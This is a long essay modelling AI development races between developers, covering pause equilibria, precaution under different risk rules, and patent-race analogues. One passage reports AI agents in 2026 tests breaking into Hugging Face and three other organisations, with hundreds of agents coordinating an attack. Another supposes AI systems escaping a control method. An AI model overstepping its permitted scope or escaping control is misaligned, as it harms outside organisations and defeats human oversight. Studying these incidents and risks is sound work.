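If enough developers would stop when others stop, the race may continue mainly because developers believe nobody will stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows this for two developers under the winner-only rule. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But a developer that breaks a joint pause is in the same position as the table's developer with no rivals, and gains nothing by racing if the danger is high enough.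 If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side wants to break the pause once the chance of doom exceeds 10 percent. The threshold falls to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

Racing together is also an equilibrium at those levels of danger, because joining the race is still worthwhile when the rival is equally dangerous. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author says that pausing can become the only equilibrium if a loser's system can also cause doom. The separate-hazards column shows this at 70 percent, where building is not worthwhile with or without rivals.

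*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two states. Under some conditions in the model, racing is the only stable outcome even if both states think it will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than the catastrophe. Under other conditions, the leading state pauses on its own because it is likely to win and would then be responsible for the disaster.

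Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a more hopeful result than Tan by letting firms respond to each other. In their model, two firms develop a technology, and each sees immediately when the other stops, which is permanent. Only further development is dangerous, so a firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built. When the risk is low, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

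Suppose that another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent if its rival stopped developing, but has a 3 percent chance of permanently ending both firms' profits. If one firm stops, the other will then stop too. Each firm can predict this, so it can stop first and expect its rival to follow. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the firms stop by the time the risk of continuing is as large as the gain, as long as each firm is rational, knows the other is rational, and can see the other's decisions immediately.

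In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic reportedly both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, their companies are not racing out of fatalism about the technology, and a pause that rivals could see and trust might change what the companies do.

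## Why diluted winning chances can make each developer more careful

Under the worst-developer rule, which Polborn assumes, a newcomer reduces the reward for hurrying, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals to beat. The harm that one developer can expect to do by hurrying hardly changes with the number of rivals, so if the reward falls enough, each developer takes more care. In the races that Armstrong and Gan describe, a newcomer does reduce that harm, so everyone hurries more.

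### A race towards an unknown threshold

Each developer chooses how loosely to restrain its technology, represented by a number x between 0 and some maximum. A higher x means less precaution. Polborn assumes that x is completely safe up to some level and that raising it further increases the chance of reaching the unknown threshold, although even the maximum may turn out to be harmless.

If there is no disaster, x is also the developer's strength in a Tullock contest with decisiveness α. Polborn notes that one can also read the chance of winning as a market share, in which case a higher α gives the strongest developer a larger share.

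A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without lowering total risk, so it does better to loosen its precautions, at least until it matches that rival. Polborn concludes that all developers choose the same x in any equilibrium without random choices, even if some care about winning much more than others. That shared x depends on the developer that values winning most, because it has the strongest reason to loosen further. From here on, v is that developer's relative prize, and newcomers have the same v, because one that valued winning more could undo the results below.

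Each developer's own danger is then the same as total risk, so in this race more precaution always means less total risk.

In Polborn's model, a lone developer has no reason to leave the safe range, but two developers always leave it, because the first small step beyond the safe limit improves a developer's chance of winning and adds almost no danger.

### Where loosening stops paying

Suppose N developers have all chosen the same x and one of them loosens its precautions by raising its x by 1 percent. Its chance of winning rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. Polborn measures the added danger by the survival elasticity ε, the percentage by which the chance of no disaster falls when x rises by 1 percent. For instance, if that chance falls from 60 to 58.8 percent, ε is 2.

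A win is still worth v, and a disaster still costs 1 + v/N. The chance of no disaster multiplies both the gain and the loss from loosening, so it cancels. The developer has no reason to take another small step once ε is at least as large as the expression on the left here:

α(N − 1)v / (N²(1 + v/N)) = ε

The left-hand side measures each developer's incentive to loosen precautions. With two developers, α = 3 and v = 0.1, it is 0.071, so each keeps loosening until loosening by a further 1 percent would cut the chance of avoiding disaster by 0.071 percent. With ten developers and the same α and v, the incentive is 0.027, so each stops sooner.

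Raising N in this expression lowers each developer's gain from loosening precautions, but it also reduces the expected prize each would lose in a disaster. Which effect is larger depends on v. With v = 0.1, adding a third developer reduces the gain by 11 percent and the loss by only 1.6 percent, because most of the loss is the developer's own life or business.

With v = 1, a third developer reduces the gain and the loss by the same 11 percent, so precaution doesn't change. A fourth reduces the gain by 16 percent and the loss by only 6 percent, so the developers become more careful. Polborn uses this condition to show that when v is at most 1, no developer after the second adds to the temptation. A lone developer isn't tempted at all, so the temptation is highest with two.

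### What the risk is in numbers

Polborn works through a case in which the risk p is proportional to x. Raising x by 1 percent therefore adds 1 percent of p to the risk, and ε is p/(1 − p). For two developers with α = 3 and v = 0.1, setting ε equal to 0.071 gives a risk of 6.7 percent.

This answer does not depend on how dangerous the technology is at a given x. If the technology were twice as dangerous at every x, the developers would choose half the x and end up with the same risk. Unfortunately, if safety research halved the danger at every x, they would double x, and total risk would stay at 6.7 percent unless they reached the loosest possible choice first.

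A 6.7 percent risk also leaves both developers worse off than if they were certain to lose the race without a disaster. Each has a 46.7 percent chance of winning safely, which adds 0.047 to its expected payoff when v = 0.1, and a 6.7 percent chance of disaster, which subtracts 0.067.

Polborn's formula gives the figures in the "small steps" columns of the table. They fall steadily as the number of developers rises from two to ten, but they overstate the benefit of the extra rivals.

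| Developers | α = 3, small steps | α = 3, jumps included | α = 30, small steps | α = 30, jumps included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

The formula only ensures that nobody gains by loosening slightly, but in an equilibrium nobody can gain by loosening a lot either. Polborn states this stronger condition but does not apply it to the numerical example. The columns that include jumps show the results of applying it to that example, assuming that x can go high enough for the jump.

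The jumps matter when, for example, ten developers with α = 3 are each at the formula's risk of 2.6 percent. If one of them loosens by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by only 0.27 percentage points, which doesn't justify the added danger. If it instead doubles x, its chance of winning rises from 10 to 47 percent, while total risk rises from 2.6 to 5.2 percent. Its expected payoff increases from −0.016 to −0.007, so 2.6 percent cannot be an equilibrium. The lowest risk at which no jump would increase a developer's expected payoff is 3.4 percent.

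Jumps matter more in large fields because a developer gains much more by getting well ahead of nine rivals than of one. They also matter more when α is high, because a smaller jump is enough to get well ahead. At α = 30, going from two developers to ten cuts the risk by about a sixth, while the formula implies a cut of half. Risk in this example is still highest with two developers, but each extra rival reduces it only slightly.

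Ordinary Tullock contests, where contestants pay for their strength, have a similar problem. Under the usual formula, each contestant spends α(N − 1)/N² of the prize. Iskakov, Iskakov and Zakharov (2014), in *Equilibria in secure strategies in the Tullock contest*, note that this is an equilibrium only if α is at most N/(N − 1), which is 2 for two contestants and about 1.1 for ten. With ten contestants and α = 3, each would spend 27 percent of the prize for a 10 percent chance of winning it, and would do better by spending nothing. In Polborn's race, extra care saves no money, so nobody gains by dropping back like this and only jumps towards more danger need checking.

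With v = 0.1, the example also reverses most of Armstrong's advice about mergers. When α = 3, merging ten developers into two would roughly double the risk, from 3.4 to 6.7 percent, and only merging the last two would eliminate the risk. This holds only if each new developer brings its own resources, which the firms in the later model by Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not.

### When the prize is large

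Polborn's proof also shows what happens when v is above 1. When the number of developers goes from N to N + 1, the temptation to loosen rises if

−N² + N + 1 + v

is positive and falls if it is negative. A third developer therefore makes the race more reckless if v is above 1, a fourth if v is above 5, and a fifth if v is above 11. With v = 6 the expression is 5 for two developers, 1 for three and −5 for four. Recklessness rises up to the fourth developer and falls after that.

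The next table gives the risk in the same example at α = 1. At that value, a jump never benefits a developer unless a small step does too, so the simple formula is exact.

| Developers | v = 1 | v = 3 | v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3% | 23.1% | 27.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 25.0% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 24.3% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 23.1% | 30.4% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 17.2% | 25.2% |

A larger prize makes the race more dangerous whenever there are two or more developers. It also raises the number of developers needed before adding rivals starts to help, because the expected prize makes up a larger share of what each developer would lose in a disaster, and the expected prize shrinks as more rivals join.

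Polborn considers the assumption that v is at most 1 to be mild. That is probably right if the disaster is human extinction, since a developer with v = 6 would accept a rise of six percentage points in the risk of extinction to raise its chance of winning by one point. But Polborn also allows for smaller catastrophes, such as AI replacing most traditional jobs so quickly that society suffers badly. A company might well gain more from leading the industry than it would lose in such an upheaval, in which case v could be above 1. A company that puts little weight on harm to others could also have a high v, even for a much worse disaster.

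Gan's model of AI laboratories sets v at 3. At that value, Polborn's expression implies that the race is most reckless with three developers. Gan gets the same number in the version of the model where each laboratory's hazard stays fixed as others join. The results match because a newcomer affects both contests in the same way when all competitors are level, and because in both models a catastrophe makes a developer lose its own business or life plus its expected share of the prize.

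In that version, the hurdle for a month's delay is 7.5 percent for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four, 7.5 for five and 5.4 for ten, whereas it rises steadily in Gan's main calculation. Beyond three laboratories, diluted winning chances therefore make each one more willing to delay, though each newcomer still adds its own hazard.

### The safest equilibrium is one of many

All of these risks are for the safest equilibrium, but Polborn's race has others. If everyone else has chosen the loosest possible x, a developer that takes more care only reduces its own chance of winning. Everyone choosing the loosest possible x is therefore an equilibrium for any N, α and v.

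In the proportional example, every level of risk between the safest equilibrium and the maximum is also an equilibrium. With α = 3 and v = 0.1, two developers may settle at any risk from 6.7 percent upwards, and ten at any risk from 3.4 percent upwards. Adding eight developers therefore makes a safer race possible in this model but does not guarantee it.

Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium because all the developers prefer it. He follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 studied public goods that depend only on the smallest contribution, as a flood defence depends on its lowest stretch of wall. Hirshleifer argued that people contributing to such goods will naturally settle on the best equilibrium. Polborn adds that if the developers move one after another instead of all at once, only the safest equilibrium remains.

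Experiments suggest that this assumption is reasonable for two people but not for a large group. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 without knowing the others' picks. In Weber's version, everyone earns 90 cents if all pick 7. Anyone who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents, and picking 1 guarantees 30 cents. As in Polborn's race, being more careful than the least careful player brings no benefit and leaves the player worse off.

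By the fifth round, 86 percent of the 37 pairs had reached the best outcome, in which everyone picks 7. Of the 27 groups of three, 18 percent had reached it, and in 37 percent the lowest choice was 1. The lowest choice was also 1 in eight of the ten groups of six and in all 14 groups of eight or more.

These players had no prize to compete for and no disaster to fear, so the percentages don't carry over to a technology race. But the results concern the same step that Polborn takes from Hirshleifer, and they suggest the opposite effect as N grows. If the loosest choice carries a risk of 30 percent, ten developers who settle on it face more than four times the danger of two who reach their safest equilibrium. That increase would far outweigh the improvement of a few percentage points in the safest equilibrium.

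How a group reaches its size also matters. In Weber's experiment, groups that grew from two players to twelve sometimes kept picking high numbers, including 7, if each entrant had seen the results of earlier rounds. When entrants had not seen them, the full-size groups always fell to 1. A laboratory or state that joins an existing race usually knows something about how careful the others have been, so a field that grows slowly may do better than one of the same size that starts all at once. Newcomers would lack this knowledge if the existing projects were hidden.

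### When a small lead decides everything

A high enough α removes every restrained equilibrium. Suppose v is 0.1, danger is proportional to x, and the loosest choice has a 50 percent chance of causing disaster. Once α is above 42, two developers will always end up at that choice, because at any lower x a slightly stronger technology wins so often that one of them will loosen further. If victory were worth only a hundredth of the loss from disaster, the same would happen once α was above about 400. Polborn proves that such a threshold exists for any prize, however small, so developers who fear a catastrophe far more than they want to win can still take the greatest risk available.

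Additional rivals raise the limit, which in the example with v = 0.1 goes from 42 for two developers to about 112 for ten. Reducing decisiveness lowers the risk far more, though. At α = 30, going from two developers to ten lowers the risk from 41.7 to 34.4 percent, whereas keeping two developers and reducing α to 3 lowers it to 6.7 percent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to adopt a powerful military technology and also finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

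Nobody has measured α for any of these races. In a war, being first to build a bomb may decide the outcome. Gan suggests that an early lead in AI matters less if customers can switch to a later model. That would be a reason to expect a lower α in a commercial race than in a military one.

Polborn also considers the case where strength has a direct cost, as when developers must invest in computing power to become stronger. A high α would then no longer guarantee maximal recklessness, because the expense could deter developers even if the danger did not. Developers that valued winning much less than the others might also choose a lower x. He expects the other results to stay much the same.

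The effect of extra rivals also depends on assuming the Tullock formula. In Armstrong's no-information race, a small cut in precaution raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or nine. If developers facing Polborn's unknown threshold competed that way, extra rivals would not change the gain from cutting precaution but would slightly reduce the loss from a disaster. When v is 0.1, that loss would be about 4 percent smaller with ten developers than with two. Developers would therefore become slightly less careful as the field grew.

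## Whose carelessness causes the disaster

As rivals join, teams in Armstrong's model become less careful, while developers in Polborn's become more careful. Comparing the models directly cannot explain why, because they use different contests and make different assumptions about the prize and what the competitors know. A better test keeps one race and changes only the rule for who can cause the disaster. That change is enough to reverse the effect of adding a rival on total risk.

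### One contest under three rules

The calculation in this part is not from any of the papers. It uses a Tullock contest with α = 1 and a relative prize v of 0.5, so the gain from winning is half the loss that a disaster causes a developer that has not won. Each of N equally strong developers chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. F is the chance that one developer's technology would cause a disaster at the looseness that developer has chosen.

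A developer's F is proportional to its looseness, so loosening by 1 percent raises its F by 1 percent, for example from 10 to 10.1 percent. It also adds (N − 1)/N² percentage points to the developer's chance of winning. Developers keep loosening until the harm to them from another small step would equal the benefit.

Under the worst-developer rule, a developer that loosens beyond the others raises total risk by the full amount. A disaster costs it 1 plus its expected prize, v/N. It stops when

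(1 − F) × v(N − 1)/N² = F × (1 + v/N)

which is the same as

F/(1 − F) = v(N − 1)/(N²(1 + v/N))

With two developers, the right-hand side is 0.125/1.25, or 0.1, which gives F = 9.1 percent. With ten, it is 0.045/1.05, or about 0.043, which gives F = 4.1 percent. All the developers test the same threshold, so F is also the total risk.

Under the separate-hazards rule, the chance that the others avoid disaster multiplies both the gain and the harm, so it cancels, as it did in the decision whether to join a race. The condition and each developer's F are therefore the same as before, but total risk is now 1 − (1 − F)^N, which is 17.4 percent for two developers and 34.3 percent for ten.

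The winner-only rule leads to a different condition. A developer that loosens slightly may win in place of a rival that would have been just as dangerous, so the switch itself adds no danger. The gain is the extra chance of a safe prize, (1 − F) × v(N − 1)/N², as under the other rules. The harm is smaller, because the developer's looseness matters only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/N. In that case a disaster costs it the whole prize as well, so the harm is F(1 + v)/N. When the two are equal,

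F/(1 − F) = v/(1 + v) × (N − 1)/N

This is 1/6 with two developers, which gives a risk of 14.3 percent, and 0.3 with ten, which gives 23.1 percent. The winner is as careless as everybody else, so F is again the total risk.

| Developers (N) | Worst-developer rule, total risk | Separate hazards, each developer's risk | Separate hazards, total risk | Winner-only rule, total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
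| 2 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 34.3% | 23.1% |

For a given F, a developer gains 64 percent less from loosening in a field of ten than in a field of two, whichever rule applies. Under the first two rules, its loss in a disaster falls by only 16 percent, from 1.25 to 1.05, so it takes more care. Under the winner-only rule, its looseness matters in one race out of ten instead of one out of two, so the expected harm falls by 80 percent. Because this exceeds the 64 percent fall in the gain, the developer takes less care.

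Under separate hazards, adding developers makes each one more careful but still raises total risk. With ten developers instead of two, each poses less than half as much risk, but the total about doubles. The extra care still helps a good deal. If each of the ten had posed the same 9.1 percent risk as each of the two, total risk would have been 61 percent.

Under separate hazards, total risk in this contest rises with every entrant whatever the prize, although by less each time. This is because N times a developer's odds of disaster, F/(1 − F), equals v(N − 1)/(N + v), which grows with N for any positive v. With v = 0.5, total risk never exceeds 39 percent, and under the winner-only rule it never exceeds 25 percent.

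The figures for the worst-developer rule describe the safest of its many equilibria. Under the other two rules, a developer's own care always makes disaster somewhat less likely, and each rule has only one symmetric equilibrium.

### When each laboratory brings its own hazard

Gan's main model holds the industry's total hazard fixed, so it leaves out the adding up of hazards across laboratories that raises total risk in the separate-hazards column. In his variant with a fixed hazard per laboratory, each laboratory's hazard is a third of the combined hazard of three laboratories, however many others there are.

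In the variant, the part of a laboratory's hurdle that comes from the contest is proportional to

(1 − 1/N) × 3/(3 + N)

when the prize is worth three times a laboratory's other business. The left factor grows as more of the prize would otherwise go to rivals. The right factor is the prize as a share of everything the laboratories could gain together, and it shrinks as each newcomer brings another business that a disaster would destroy. Their product is 0.30 for two laboratories, 0.33 for three, 0.32 for four and 0.30 for five. The pull of the contest is strongest with three, yet total risk rises all the way from one laboratory to five in Gan's calculation.

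Each laboratory has the same incentive to hurry whether two or five are racing, so it works at the same pace and is equally dangerous. The only difference is that five laboratories could cause the catastrophe instead of two.

Gan's other results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Both cases have a hurdle of 7.5 percent a month. In one of his sensitivity checks, three laboratories with a hurdle of 6.8 percent spend a quarter of their computing power on capability research and face a 66 percent chance of catastrophe. With a hurdle of 8.3 percent, they spend half and face a 75 percent chance. Three laboratories with a hurdle of 7.5 percent would therefore face a chance between 66 and 75 percent. Scaling the cumulative hazard to the number of laboratories gives 51 to 60 percent for two and 83 to 90 percent for five. A lone laboratory would face about 4 percent, because it has nobody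 to race.

In the main model, five laboratories spend 95 percent of their computing power on capability research and face an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. In the variant, they spend at most half, yet the total risk is higher. A regulator who looked only at each laboratory's speed would therefore mistake the slower industry for the safer one.

Gan presents the rise in total risk as a result of his particular numbers, not as a general rule. In another version of the model where delay is more valuable, laboratories might slow down enough to outweigh the added hazard, though they never do in the Tullock contest above.

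### Dangers that come only from the winner

The winner-only rule suits a technology whose first success decides the outcome, as Armstrong and colleagues expect of AI. They add in a footnote that a team has still "won" if its low precautions lead it to create a disastrous AI before anyone else succeeds. Their rule can therefore cover an accident during development, as long as the system involved is the one that would have ended the race.

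The rule does not cover a system that is powerful enough to cause a disaster but too weak to win. If such systems come first, several developers may have one at the same time, and any of them could cause a disaster. The rule also fails if the losers continue after somebody has won. Polborn points out that in his model each developer ends up with a product to compete with. A market where several companies sell AI systems at once looks more like that model.

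Emery-Xu and colleagues study cases between the extremes, where the safety of both the winner and the loser affects the risk. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the responsibility grows, whatever the states know about each other's capabilities.

The same thing happens in the Tullock contest used above. With two developers, total risk is 14.3 percent if only the winner's looseness counts, and 16.7 percent if the risk is the average of the winner's F and the loser's F. A developer that causes a disaster after winning destroys its own prize, which gives it an extra reason to be careful. A loser has no prize to destroy, so shifting responsibility towards losers weakens that reason.

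The danger might still come only from the winner in a war, where the victor can shut down the other side's programme, or if one company's AI became capable enough to prevent all others from operating. In both cases, the winner has to stop its rivals before their technology does any harm.

### Accidents in training and testing

Each developer adds a separate hazard if its own mistakes can cause the disaster while it is still building or testing the technology. Gan distinguishes two such hazards. "Step hazard" comes from training a more capable model before anyone knows how it will behave, and grows with the amount of capability added. "State hazard" comes from running the models a laboratory already has, and builds up month by month. The baseline assumes each contributes half of the total on the full-speed path.

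Step and state hazards both arise during the takeoff period, before any laboratory wins the commercial prize, and a laboratory that eventually loses contributes to them as much as the winner. A laboratory that pauses training of stronger models ends its step hazard at once, but its state hazard continues for as long as it runs its existing models, although further safety research reduces that hazard.

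In 2026, tests at two AI developers harmed outside organisations before either developer had won anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026), by a group that evaluates AI systems, covers one case. During a test of hacking ability in July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

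The other developer, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The two cases show that tests at more than one developer can cause harm outside the company. Greater care at OpenAI could not have corrected the way Anthropic had set up its tests. Neither case came close to a shared disaster, and they do not show how likely one is.

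Some models assume that an unreleased system can't cause a disaster during a test. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a fixed rate. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In one extension, firms can hide new capabilities, which create neither profit nor risk until they are deployed. This assumption makes it possible to study secrecy by itself.

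### A flaw common to every system

The worst-developer rule applies only if the danger is the same for everybody, as the risk of igniting the atmosphere was for the American and German atomic bomb programmes. Polborn quotes the mathematician Stan Ulam, who said that Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first bomb test that ignition would be a miracle and that he put the chance of a miracle at about ten percent.

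Whether a bomb of a given power ignites the air doesn't depend on who tests it. If Fermi's ten percent had been a serious estimate, a second programme testing an equally powerful bomb would have left the total risk at ten percent, rather than raising it to 19 percent as an independent risk of the same size would have. After one safe test, anyone could have repeated it without adding to this danger.

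In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh make a similar assumption about AI and other technologies. Disaster strikes when the most advanced technology crosses an unknown threshold, however far behind the rival is. A newcomer that never takes the lead would therefore add no danger of its own, though it might still push the leader to go further.

They also discuss what might happen if a second firm close to the frontier added almost as much to the danger as the leader. A firm that stopped would then make further development less dangerous for its rivals, which they conjecture could encourage those rivals to race for longer. If they are right, the rule for whose carelessness counts affects how firms respond to a rival's withdrawal, as well as how a new entrant changes the total risk. A withdrawal might prompt the others to stop when only the frontier matters, but encourage them to keep racing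 when every advanced system adds to the danger.

But a flaw shared by every system justifies the worst-developer rule only if it causes a disaster either every time or never. Suppose all developers use the same training method, which leaves the same defect in all their systems, but each deployed system has only an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster through that defect. Two systems then carry a 9.8 percent risk of disaster, and ten carry a 40 percent risk. The separate-hazards rule applies here because each additional system is another chance for the shared defect to cause a disaster.

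Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of treating laboratories as independent sources of danger when they depend on the same untested belief, for instance that a certain method keeps AI systems under control. If the belief is false above some level of capability and every system above that level escapes, ten laboratories with equally capable systems are no more dangerous than one. Multiplying their chances of avoiding disaster would then greatly exaggerate the total risk.

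Most real technologies probably combine shared and independent dangers. A laboratory might use the same basic method as all its rivals and still make its own errors in applying it. The Tullock contest can include both by splitting each developer's danger between a common threshold and accidents of its own. If each source accounts for half the danger, total risk in the safest equilibrium rises from 13.6 percent with two developers to 17.0 percent with three, 19.3 percent with five and 20.8 percent with ten.

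If the common threshold accounts for 80 percent of each developer's danger, total risk is about 11 percent with two developers, 12 percent with three or five, and 11 percent again with ten. A third developer adds nothing to total risk only if the common threshold accounts for about 95 percent of each developer's danger.

These percentages apply only to equally strong developers with v = 0.5 and α = 1, and nobody has measured how much of the danger from advanced AI is common to all systems. Still, a fairly small amount of separate danger is enough to cancel the benefit Polborn finds in additional rivals. His result is convincing for the atmosphere, where nearly all the danger was common, but much weaker for AI laboratories that can each have their own accidents.

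## What resources and appetite for risk the newcomer brings

Most of the newcomers considered so far have been as strong and as keen to win as the developers already in the race. Real newcomers differ in both respects. A state that starts its own programme may bring people and computing power that were not in the race before. A start-up that hires its staff from the leading laboratories brings almost nothing new, and a company that splits in two adds a rival without adding resources.

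These cases can have opposite effects on precaution. In the earlier raffle, an extra ticket was worth more when ten people divided the 100 tickets than when two did. If eight newcomers instead bring 50 tickets each, the same number each of the first two people holds, the increase in the chance of winning from an extra ticket falls from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.18.

Newcomers in Polborn's race bring their own resources. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide a fixed pool, so their finding that more firms means more speed does not contradict Polborn's. A new AI laboratory probably falls between these two cases, since it raises new money but competes with the others for the same chips and researchers.

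### Paying once or paying as the race goes on

The patent-race models on which Gan builds had produced a similar disagreement by 1980. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, has identical firms race for one innovation. Each pays once, at the start, for a research programme. A larger payment x buys a higher success rate h(x), and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. If V is the prize, a the combined success rate of the rivals and r the interest rate, a firm's expected profit is

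V × h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

Once there are at least two firms, each invests less with every firm that joins.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model, change only how firms pay. A firm still has a fixed cost K at the start, but x is now a running cost that stops when somebody succeeds:

(V × h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − K

Each firm now invests more as others join, provided the firms do not overreact to one another's spending.

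In Loury's race, the firm pays the same amount whether it wins or loses, and an extra rival makes it less likely to win the prize. In Lee and Wilde's, an extra rival also shortens the period over which the firm pays. Success brings the firm V but ends its participation in the race, which was worth W. The firm therefore raises its spending until h′(x) × (V − W) = 1, where h′(x) is the extra success rate from one more unit of spending. With more rivals, someone else will probably win soon, so W is smaller and the firm spends more to succeed sooner.

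The following illustrative numbers do not come from either paper. The success rate per year is the square root of x, where x is measured as a share of the prize, and the interest rate is zero.

| Firms | Loury: single payment per firm | Loury: expected length of race | Lee and Wilde: yearly spending per firm | Lee and Wilde: expected length of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% of prize | 17 months | 11.1% of prize | 18 months |
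| 3 | 11.1% | 12 months | 16.0% | 10 months |
| 5 | 8.0% | 8.5 months | 19.8% | 5.4 months |
| 10 | 4.5% | 5.7 months | 22.4% | 2.5 months |

As more firms compete, the innovation arrives sooner in both races. Each firm's total running cost also falls in both. In Lee and Wilde's, it falls because the race gets so much shorter. Each firm can expect to spend about 17 percent of the prize before somebody succeeds when there are two firms, and about 5 percent when there are ten.

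A developer can take on danger all at once or over time. A single training run with a powerful new method resembles Loury's one-time payment, because the developer accepts the risk once. Running poorly understood systems month after month is more like Lee and Wilde's running cost, if the race ends when one developer succeeds and that success makes everybody's systems harmless.

Neither paper includes a disaster, but one is easy to add to Lee and Wilde's race. Suppose each developer chooses how much danger to accept per month, its monthly chance of success grows with the square root of that danger, and the hazards are separate. With the same payoffs as before, total risk is v(N − 1)/(N + v). If v = 0.5, total risk is 20 percent with two developers, 29 percent with three, 36 percent with five and 43 percent with ten.

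With ten developers, each accepts nine times as much danger per month as with two. Carrying on in the race of ten is worth −0.4 to a developer, so a disaster, at −1, is only 0.6 worse. Pessimism about rivals matters here because a quick victory also stops their dangerous work. It made no difference to precaution when developers chose once and for all under separate hazards. Despite the greater monthly danger, each developer's own chance of causing the disaster over the whole race falls from 10 percent with two developers to about 4 percent with ten, because the race is so much shorter.

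*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that no firm can pull ahead in the patent-race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, because a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of discovery. In races where firms can pull ahead, a follower may give up unless it has some way to get past the leader, even if its chances are almost as good as the leader's. A newcomer that starts well behind might then have little effect on the race. Reinganum lets firms adjust their spending during the race and finds that the effect of extra rivals depends on how fully the winner captures the rewards. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, argue that the number of firms need not matter.

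### A newcomer that wants to win more than the others

In Polborn's race, every developer's precaution depends on the developer with the highest relative prize, v. If danger is proportional to looseness, α is 1, and two developers each have v = 0.1, total risk in the safest equilibrium is 2.3 percent. Adding a third developer with the same v lowers total risk to 2.1 percent, but adding one with v = 1 raises it to 14.3 percent.

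The two cautious developers also end up at 14.3 percent, because everyone in this race matches the least careful developer. A cautious newcomer therefore doesn't make the others more careful. If two developers with v = 1 are already racing and one with v = 0.1 joins them, the newcomer loosens its precautions to match theirs, and the risk stays at 14.3 percent.

Cautious developers respond differently to a newcomer under separate hazards. With two developers at v = 0.1, each has a 2.3 percent chance of causing a disaster, and total risk is 4.6 percent. A newcomer with v = 1 raises total risk to 8.8 percent, but the other two each reduce their own chance of causing a disaster to 0.8 percent. Because they are now unlikely to win, they would gain less from hurrying a little more.

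Nobody can know in advance how much the next developer will want to win. Suppose each developer's v is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The highest of N such numbers is on average N/(N + 1), which is 0.67 for two developers and 0.75 for three. Putting this average into Polborn's condition gives an incentive to loosen precautions of

α(N − 1) / (N(N + 2))

This is an approximation and does not appear in Polborn's paper. The table compares it with a race in which the highest v stays at 0.67.

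| Developers (N) | Expected highest v | Incentive to loosen, divided by α | The same if the highest v stays at 0.67 | Total risk at α = 1, with changing v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 11.8% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.107 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.114 | 0.094 | 10.3% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 7.0% |

The most dangerous race now has three developers instead of two. The peak stays at three when the incentive itself is averaged over all possible values of v, instead of being approximated from the average v. The averaged incentive is 0.122 for two developers, 0.132 for three and 0.124 for four. Beyond three, the fall in each developer's chance of winning reduces the danger more than the growing chance of an unusually eager rival increases it.

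Polborn's conclusion holds less well if eager developers are rare but extreme. Suppose nine developers in ten have v = 0.1 and the tenth has v = 1. The chance that a race includes at least one eager developer is 19 percent with two developers, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. Average total risk rises from 4.6 percent with two developers to 5.4 percent with three and a peak of 5.7 percent with five, then falls to 5.2 percent with ten. If everyone had v = 0.1, each rival beyond the second would have lowered average total risk.

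*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI development may suffer from the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can take a step alone, the least cautious member decides whether it happens, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who will take it.

A newcomer can also make its rivals less careful if they suspect it of being reckless. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm race, each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. A rational firm would rather stop if its rival did too. Yet when the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both are rational. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. The model does not cover larger fields, but trust in all of one's rivals is harder to sustain when there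 are many. If each rival is independently rational with a probability of 95 percent, the chance that all nine rivals in a field of ten are rational is only 63 percent.

### When teams copy whoever wins

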